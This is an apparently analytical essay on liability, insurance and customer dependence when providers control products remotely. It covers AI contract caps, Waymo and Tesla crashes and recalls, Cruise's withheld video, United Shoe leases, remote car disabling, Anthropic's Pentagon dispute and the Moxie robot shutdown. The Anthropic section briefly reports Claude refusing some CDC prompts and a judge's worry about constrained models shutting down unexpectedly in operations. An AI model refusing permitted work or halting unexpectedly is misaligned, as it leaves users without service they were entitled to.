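AI companies use contract terms much like CrowdStrike's, with even lower limits for individuals. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 provided ChatGPT "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 limited most claims to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A business that paid $50,000 a year to automate its billing could lose millions because of a bad update and could recover only $50,000.

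Both companies, like Google, offer business customers more generous protection against copyright claims. They provide an indemnity, a commitment to cover the customer's legal costs and damages if a third party claims that the model's output infringes copyright. This is useful but narrow, since it doesn't cover a customer's losses when the model starts giving worse answers. Ordinary software contracts contain similar promises about intellectual property, and CrowdStrike reports that its indemnities and warranties have never cost it a material amount.

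The terms include less about changes to the model. Anthropic's stated policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which gives a business time to test a replacement. OpenAI promised to announce subtle updates to ChatGPT, but it made that promise in a blog post, which a customer would struggle to enforce as a contract.

None of these limits applies to a pedestrian or a fraud victim who never used the system, because the duty not to injure a stranger comes from the general law. It is less clear whether they apply to a dead user's family, because the family inherits some of its claims from the user, and those claims are subject to any valid contract terms. If the user was a child, the family can often argue that the contract never bound the child.

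A contract can still determine who ultimately pays for a third party's injury. OpenAI's 2024 terms also required businesses to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from their use of the service. A person injured by a shop's chatbot might win damages from OpenAI, which could try to recover the money from the shop. This leaves the victim no worse off as long as somebody pays, but it weakens the safety incentive because the shop cannot retrain the model or test the next update before it arrives.

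### Insuring a fault that everyone shares

Insurance can pay for losses that a contract leaves with the customer, but central updates make those losses unusually hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are unrelated, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the businesses rely on the same model and fail only when an update breaks it for everyone, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs access to far more money in the second case. Rolls-Royce had this problem when most of its Trent 1000 engines shared a flaw.

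Some insurers have responded by declining to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. By contrast, in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits the risk of a bad update quite well, because the insurer assesses the system first and pays if it later deteriorates. The insurer also has a reason to ask whether the customer can pin a version and how the provider stages its releases.

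The CrowdStrike outage shows that even a customer with insurance may have trouble getting paid. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports on a dispute between United Airlines and a cyber insurer, which told a federal court in Illinois that it owes nothing because third parties have already fully compensated United. CrowdStrike has offered settlements to some customers and expects its own insurers to cover those payments in full. That helps the customers who settle, but it gives CrowdStrike a reason to be more careful only if its insurers raise their prices or insist on better testing.

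## Robotaxis compared with cars sold to drivers

Waymo and Tesla can both change how thousands of cars drive by sending them new software. Waymo owns its cars, runs them without a driver and sells rides in them. Tesla sells most of its cars to people who must supervise the software from the driver's seat. Comparing the two helps show what ownership adds when a company can already send updates, although Tesla's human drivers complicate the comparison considerably.

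### Buying, subscribing and riding

Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can handle most of a trip, including turns and traffic lights. For years, American customers could buy it, most recently for $8,000, or subscribe for $99 a month. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would offer it only by subscription after 14 February.

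A subscription gives Tesla income it can lose if customers are unhappy, and on Smith's theory each renewal might count as a new sale. But it does not change the driver's job. Tesla tells subscribers, as it told buyers, that the software needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A subscriber who looks at a phone while the car runs a red light is just as responsible as a driver who bought the software for $8,000. Tesla also collects the same fee however often the driver has to take over, unlike an engine maker paid by the flying hour.

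Tesla's robotaxi service is a bigger change. It began in Austin in June 2025 with cars that Tesla owned and an employee in the passenger seat who could stop them. Tesla began offering some rides without an employee in January 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla started with an employee in the driver's seat, so customers there were buying a ride from a human driver assisted by software. Musk has also promised that owners will be able to add their own cars to the service, which would mean Tesla was driving cars it didn't own.

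| Arrangement | Who owns the car | Who is responsible for watching the road | Who is likely to face the first claim after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla software, bought outright | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| Tesla software, by subscription | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| Tesla robotaxi with an employee at the wheel | Tesla | The employee | Tesla, as the employer |
| Tesla robotaxi with nobody at the wheel | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla |
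| Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |

The person at the wheel can face criminal charges even when a company owns the car. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the employee who was supposed to be watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Benavides v. Tesla

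Tesla can still owe large damages when one of its customers drives carelessly. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

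McGee settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and pointed out that his foot had been on the accelerator, which stopped the system from braking. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the blame. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

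In the terms of the earlier model, Tesla's ordinary share of the harm was a third, but punitive damages raised what it owed to nearly twice the whole harm. A company in its position has a strong reason to take care if it expects similar verdicts, though it is uncertain whether it should. The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). They asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million.

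The plaintiffs needed Tesla's data to make their case. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a recording from its cameras and sensors. Tesla said for years that it could not find the recording, until an expert for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla said it had not realized it had the data. Unlike a hosted chatbot, the car had a computer that someone other than the developer could examine.

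### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

Someone injured by a robotaxi does not have to separate the company's fault from a customer's. The Graves Amendment protects a rental firm from claims over its customers' driving, but a robotaxi customer does no driving. Passengers may have a further advantage in California, which requires anyone who carries people for payment to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety. Pedestrians have to prove ordinary negligence or a defect in the car. Courts have not settled whether to compare driving software to a careful human driver or judge it as a product.

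The best-known claim ended in a settlement, so it did not resolve that question. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

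Cruise's dealings with regulators hurt the company more than the claim did. Its staff showed officials a video of the crash over a poor internet connection and did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen the footage only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days later.

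Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in penalties to state and federal authorities, including a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. It cited cost and competition, so the crash was not the only reason. Still, losing permission to operate shut down Cruise's whole business for months, a much larger loss than the penalties or even the settlement. Such an order would do much less harm to a carmaker that sells its cars, because its customers would keep driving the cars they had already bought.

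### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

With the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the United Kingdom has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for a car that drives itself. The Act classifies cars by what they can do, regardless of who owns them. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to step in. Software that needs constant supervision, like Tesla's, does not qualify, so the person using it remains the driver whether they bought it or pay monthly.

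Each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which takes responsibility for how the car drives. The Act then distinguishes two situations:

- If somebody is in a position to take the controls, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, they are immune from prosecution for how it drives. They still have to be fit to drive and to take over when the car asks them to, and they lose the immunity if they ignore the request for too long.
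- If the car can travel without such a person, as a robotaxi does, a licensed operator has to oversee the trip and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A company like Waymo could be both the authorized entity and the operator.

Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light while its owner reads a newspaper behind the wheel. She has committed no driving offence. The regulator can demand changes from the company behind the software, fine it, or suspend its authorization. If the car hits a cyclist, a 2018 law requires the owner's insurer to pay the cyclist first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the company. The cyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective. Most of the responsibility has therefore moved to the company, even though it doesn't own the car.

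After the car goes on sale, the company must still ensure that it meets the standard, which the Act ties to careful and competent human drivers, and must share safety information with the authorities. Withholding or falsifying this information can be a crime, with a heavier sentence if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. A company that acted as Cruise did would have risked more than a modest fine under the Act.

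Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024 but needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for the full scheme. It also planned to allow small driverless pilot services from spring 2026, under a separate permit.

### A fault around school buses

American law leaves more to the operator, and Waymo's recalls show how one operator behaves. Drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, but in late 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

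Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts what other road users will do, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. By 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, a staged rollout had reached all 3,067 cars. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

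Waymo did not decide to call this a recall until 2 December, after it had finished the work. It had no other owners or dealers to notify, because it owned every car. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, so Waymo was not acting entirely on its own initiative.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

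That answer came from the remote assistance service that Waymo runs, so no update to the driving software would have corrected it. A car sold without remote assistance could not have made the mistake. A wrong answer from a remote assistant is also easier for an injured child's lawyer to explain to a jury than a flaw in a prediction model.

Waymo could have stopped its cars from driving near schools. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service in school districts, and that Waymo refused because it thought its fixes were sufficient. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether they were on 9 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under investigation happened after Waymo said every car had the new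 software. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time.

### Off the freeway three times

Waymo's other recent recalls follow a similar pattern. The company can quickly stop its cars from doing something dangerous, but teaching them to do it safely takes much longer.

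| Fault | Cars recalled | First response | Later fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Stricter weather limits and new maps, in place by 20 April | Still in development when the recall began |
| Entering freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | No freeway driving from 19 May | New software in all driverless cars by 29 June |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Still in development |
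| Misreading officers who direct traffic (November 2026) | 4,488 | New software, complete by 6 November | None needed so far |

The flood figures come from NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The November figures come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

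The freeway problem has come back twice. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways again, updated the software and began returning them on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

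The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. It reported no injuries or collisions in the closed lanes.

A robotaxi that avoids freeways is slower and probably earns less, which gives Waymo a reason to solve the problem quickly but also to believe too soon that it has succeeded. In June Waymo decided for itself that it had solved the problem, and within four months its cars were driving in closed lanes again. California has now taken over that decision from Waymo, which was easy to do because one company controls every car.

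Tesla's largest Autopilot recall shows how customer ownership can make a safety problem harder to fix. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent out the remedy over the air. NHTSA opened an inquiry the following April, after more crashes. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. Tesla could send software about as fast as Waymo could, but it left some of the decision to the drivers whose behavior it was trying to change. In both companies' cases, a regulator later asked whether the fix had worked.

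### Are the robotaxis safer?

Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers in every major comparison. The newest figures are the company's own, from September 2026. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over that distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the reduction as 82%. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,025 for human drivers.

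Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, so comparisons involving outsiders are valuable:

| Who made the comparison | Miles | Benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Human drivers over an equivalent distance | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, July 2026 | About 50 million | Human drivers, at 4.06 crashes per million miles | 1.28 crashes per million miles, or 68% fewer |
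| Di Lillo and colleagues, of the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against all human drivers | 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims |
| The same researchers | 25.3 million | Claims against drivers of the newest cars | 86% and 90% fewer |

The institute's figures, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), are the most independent because insurers fund the institute and Waymo does not run it. The percentages differ partly because the studies count different things. For example, a scratched bumper may count as a crash or lead to a claim even if nobody is injured.

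Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash records for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. Companies have to report even some minor crashes of driverless cars, while many human drivers never report theirs, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. With an advantage of 68%, driverless cars could still be safer even if that estimate were fairly far off. Even 271 million miles provides little data on the rarest crashes, such as fatal ones, because American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 90 million miles.

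*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, that divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. They often happen because a driver is distracted, impatient or looking the wrong way, and a computer with sensors on every side avoids these mistakes no matter who owns it.

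These studies can't show how much of Waymo's safety advantage comes from keeping its cars rather than selling them. Waymo's cars also have lidar, which measures distances with lasers and which few privately owned cars carry. They drive in areas that Waymo has mapped and tested, under permits that regulators can withdraw, and they have no human driver who might be drunk or texting. The insurance study rules out the explanation that Waymo's cars are safer because they are newer, since the advantage hardly shrinks against the newest human-driven cars, but it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

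Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not solve the problem. The crash record of supervised Teslas leaves out crashes that drivers prevented and includes crashes that drivers caused by trusting the software too much. Tesla's own robotaxis are a better match for Waymo's, but each company owns its fleet, so that comparison would leave out cars sold to drivers.

Some of the differences between robotaxis and cars sold to drivers also result from ownership. Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads and inspect their sensors because it owns them, while a private owner might still take a trip in heavy rain. A study that adjusted for weather and maintenance would therefore remove part of the benefit it was trying to measure.

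A fair test would put the same software and sensors in two groups of cars in the same city, one run by the developer and the other sold to the public. Such a test might become possible, because Waymo and Toyota announced in April 2025 that they would explore putting Waymo's technology into cars that people own. If they sell such cars, researchers could compare how often each group crashes and how long each group keeps driving with a fault after it appears.

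## Dependence on a provider that can refuse or withdraw service

When California barred Waymo from its freeways, passengers in a hurry could call an ordinary taxi, but a business that has built its work around one supplier's system can't switch so easily. American courts faced this problem long before AI, in a case about shoe factories.

### Machines that nobody could buy

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation made the main machines for every major step in shoemaking. It leased the most important ones and would not sell them. According to *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (D. Mass. 1953), the company met more than 75% of the demand for shoe machinery and dealt with about 90% of all shoe factories.

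United's standard lease gave it considerable operational control. Its staff could enter a factory at any time to inspect, repair or alter a machine, and could attach counters that the customer was not allowed to touch. The customer had to report all work done on the machine and buy every spare part from United. After a single breach, United could end the lease for every machine it covered and take the machines back.

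Four features of the leases made it hard for rivals to win customers:

- The leases ran for ten years. If they were spread evenly, only about a tenth came up for renewal each year.
- A "full capacity" clause made customers use the machine for all the work it could do, so a factory could not try a rival's machine on part of its output.
- Customers usually owed a further payment when they returned a machine.
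- United included repairs in the rent. Independent repairers therefore had little business, and a rival had to set up its own repair service before it could sell complicated machines.

Customers also gained from the arrangement. They generally made no down payment on machines that United leased but did not sell, which suited an industry of small firms. One breakdown could hold up the rest of the factory, and United had a reason to repair machines promptly because it charged by the pair for many of them, much as Rolls-Royce charged by the flying hour. A machine that shaped heel seats, for example, was leased for $2.75 a month plus one cent a pair. A factory that put 10,000 pairs a month through it paid $102.75, but only $14.75 if the machine stood idle all month.

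Judge Charles Wyzanski found that these practices had acted as barriers to competition and helped United control the market, though they were not "predatory" or "immoral". He refused to split the company into three and instead ordered it to offer for sale every type of machine it leased. United could still lease machines for up to five years at a time, but it had to drop the full capacity clause, let customers leave early for a reasonable fee, and price repairs separately. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decree in *United Shoe Machinery Corp. v. United States* (1954).

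Separate repair charges gave independent repairers a chance to compete, but they also let United earn money from breakdowns, as an engine maker does when it is paid for time and materials. The order made it easier for customers to leave and weakened one of United's reasons to build machines that lasted.

Economists still disagree about the case. Blair and Boylston Herndon (2004), in *United Shoe Machinery Revisited*, conclude that United's practices were largely good for competition and did not deserve condemnation. The per-pair charge gives that view some support, although a bundle can serve existing customers well and still keep out a rival that would have served them better. The sale option did not satisfy the government, which later asked for a stricter decree. A later order, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, required the company to give up some models entirely, including the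 machines then on lease.

IBM similarly leased its punched-card machines and early computers rather than selling them. The government sued in 1952, and IBM settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. IBM agreed to sell its machines at prices reasonably related to the rents, and to supply parts and repairs to owners. In the 1960s, other companies bought IBM's computers and leased them out for less than IBM charged, so a customer could switch to another leasing company and keep using the same model.

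A business can already rent some AI models from more than one cloud company, but all the companies hosting a given model depend on its developer for the next version.

### Four risks that need different remedies

The shoe factories' main problem was lock-in, meaning that it cost them too much to leave. A customer of a retained service also faces three other risks:

| Risk | What happens | Example | Remedies that help most |
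|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | The customer wants to leave but can't afford to | United Shoe | A sale option, portable data |
| Refusal of service | The provider cuts the customer off or forbids a use | Leased cars disabled for missed payments | Notice, outside review, a second supplier |
| Failure of the provider | The provider goes out of business | The Moxie robot | Escrow, a copy the customer can run |
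| One fault reaching everyone | An update or outage stops all customers at once | CrowdStrike | A second supplier with a different system |

These risks don't always occur together. A provider can fail even if its customers could easily have left, and having two suppliers doesn't protect a customer from a fault in the model if both suppliers rent the same one.

Lock-in is easy to underestimate with AI because the customer owns so little equipment. Suppose a business pays $100,000 a year for a hosted model, and switching to another would cost $150,000 for rewriting its instructions, repeating its tests and retraining its staff. If the business plans three years ahead, the provider can charge up to $50,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the business money.

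*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that divide a task among other companies' tools. Once a company has paid to fit its tool to one agent, the agent's owner can exploit the fact that this investment is worth less elsewhere. An open technical interface doesn't remove the problem, because the owner still decides which tools its agent uses. The paper also describes "rule debt", which builds up when a business writes its decision rules into agent instructions that have no owner, version history or test record. A business that has lost track of its rules will find it hard to move them.

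Lock-in can also make a provider less careful. In the earlier monitoring example, a provider that bore 30% of a $100 million harm paid $2 million a year for monitoring because a failure would also cost it $25 million in lost business. If half of the customers who want to leave can't, it loses only $12.5 million. Monitoring then saves the provider $1.7 million a year, less than the $2 million it costs.

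### Cars that a lender can switch off

United had to send somebody to collect its machines, but the seller of a connected product can disable it from an office. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, calls this "remote interference". *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof 2019) argues that it gives companies a new way to injure people, and that contract and tort law together protect the companies from having to pay.

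Crootof's main example is the starter-interrupt device, which lets a company stop a leased car from starting. Lenders used to wait until a customer had missed two or three payments, because sending someone to repossess a car was expensive. With the device, some acted within days. A *New York Times* report that Crootof cites described parents who could not take a child to the emergency room, people stranded in dangerous neighborhoods, and cars disabled while idling at intersections.

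Remote control also has benefits. It makes lenders more willing to lease to people with poor credit, and it avoids confrontations with repossession agents. Tesla once used an over-the-air update to shorten the Model 3's braking distance by 19 feet.

Crootof, in *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, takes an injured customer through three obstacles:

1. The contract probably allows the company to disable the device. Courts rarely enforce a limit on liability for bodily injury from consumer goods, but they often enforce one for property damage.
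2. If the contract doesn't bar the claim, the customer must show that the company broke a duty. Nobody has settled what a company owes to the users of a device that it can switch off.
3. The customer must also prove causation. If a car stalls at an intersection and another car hits it, the company will blame the other driver.

Product liability law fits poorly because it deals with defects, and a car that stops at the company's command is working as intended.

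The third obstacle seems the easiest to overcome. A collision is an obvious risk of disabling a car in traffic, and courts can hold a defendant responsible for another person's act if it was foreseeable. The parents' case is harder. As Crootof acknowledges, a car that a lender has towed away can't reach the hospital either, so it is difficult to say the device caused a new kind of harm. But a company can now disable thousands of people's cars quickly and cheaply.

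Crootof proposes that courts could refuse to enforce more of the clauses that limit liability, and could recognize an implied promise that any interference will be reasonable. They could also weigh how foreseeable and serious an injury was, so that a company would need to take more care with a pacemaker than with a fitness tracker. Crootof's *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* adds a claim for a "service defect" and suggests that companies might have to involve the state before they disable a device, as some already must before a physical repossession.

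The boldest proposal would make some companies fiduciaries, who must act in their users' interests as doctors and lawyers do. They could not cut off a device without adequate warning, or use its data to look for breaches of contract or report certain kinds of crime to the police. Applied to a hosted chatbot, the limit on reporting crime could forbid the police report that the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have made. The limit makes more sense for a fridge than for a system that a customer can use to plan an attack. A fiduciary duty for AI providers would need an exception for serious threats to other people.

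### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some customers are powerful enough to retaliate against a provider that refuses them. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on its Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) declared the company a risk to national security. Much of the account below comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

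American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a promise to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth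 announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

Anthropic and the department disagreed about who should decide. Anthropic said that the department makes military decisions but a developer knows where its own model fails. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it argued that the people who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

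The department answered that elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

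A commander has good reason to fear having to phone a supplier during an operation, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could have interfered with one. After Anthropic handed the model over to the department or a contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users typed. The government at first relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door, but later retreated from it.

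This arrangement was closer to licensing a copy of the model than to using a hosted one. Anthropic had little operational control over the models already in use, but the department still depended on it in three ways. The contract forbade some uses, although Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this. Training could also make the model itself refuse requests, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 when the ordinary commercial version rejected some prompts. Finally, the department could get the next version of Claude only from Anthropic.

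The last of these mattered in the other court case. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a challenge under the second had to go to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic told that court it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

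| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law enacted after a 2010 Senate report on foreign suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | That an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | That "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its use, even with good motives |
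| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and the order to military contractors. Both courts can be right about what their statutes mean, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagree more directly about why the government acted.

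Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. An unexpected refusal in combat could get people killed. But Lin noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test every new version before they use it, and that the government had not explained why such tests would miss a problem. The government also conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the danger is unpredictability, replacing Anthropic with another supplier would not remove it.

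Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Her warning matters for safety incentives generally. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which it lost for refusing uses it considered unsafe. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and that freedom should be enough to protect a customer that objects to a provider's terms. A designation that also drives away other companies makes it more expensive for any provider to refuse uses it considers unsafe.

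The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree to the rehearing. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

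### When the provider goes out of business

A provider can also withdraw service by going out of business. Embodied, a California company, sold Moxie, a robot costing about $800 that talked with young children to help them practice social skills. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie relied on language models in the cloud for conversation, so the robots could not keep working as sold once the company stopped paying for its servers. Owning the robot outright gave buyers little protection, and Embodied said it could not offer refunds. Some parents had to explain to a child who saw Moxie as a friend why it would stop talking.

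Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that let owners with some technical skill keep their robots working by running a replacement server on a home computer. OpenMoxie still needed an outside language model, initially from OpenAI, so these owners now depended on another provider instead of Embodied. They also took over Embodied's job of checking what the robot said to their children.

Liability law does little for the customers of a bankrupt company, and it can even cause the bankruptcy. A judgment larger than a provider's assets could stop the service for everyone else who relies on it. Compulsory insurance would pay the victims and might also keep the service running.

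### What each remedy costs in safety

The shoe factories got a right to buy their machines, and this put nobody outside the factories in much danger. A right to buy or run a copy of an AI model would protect customers from sudden cut-offs and from the developer's bankruptcy. But the developer could no longer ban a stalker from using that copy, withdraw a dangerous feature or be sure that a repair reached every copy.

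The Pentagon's arrangement is a compromise for large customers with their own security staff. The developer supplies a tested model to a secure host, and the customer controls when it runs. This limits theft and misuse better than putting a copy on every office computer, but the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the supplied copy soon goes out of date. Publishing a model's weights would give everyone the right to run a copy, but would reduce safety more.

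Providers could be required to let customers export their instructions, records and test results in a form that a rival can use. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, already requires cloud companies to help customers switch. Portability poses little safety risk, apart from the privacy risk of moving sensitive records, and it gives providers more reason to take care because customers can leave more easily. The model's behavior doesn't transfer, however, so a clinic that moves its forms and instructions to another model has to test everything again.

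**Notice periods and outside review.** How much notice customers should get depends on why the provider wants to cut them off. Suppose a provider suspects 1,000 accounts of fraud and is right about 950. Each fraudster does $200 of harm a day. Each of the 50 honest businesses loses $1,000 a day without the service and needs 30 days to switch to another provider.

| Rule | Loss to honest businesses | Harm from fraud | Total |
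|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at once, with no appeal | $1.5 million | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Give 30 days' notice | $0 | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |
| Cut off at once, with an outside decision in three days | $150,000 | $114,000 | $264,000 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer wrongly restores service to 2% of the fraudsters, giving each 30 more days. Even with those mistakes, a quick review after the cut-off does much better than either simpler rule.

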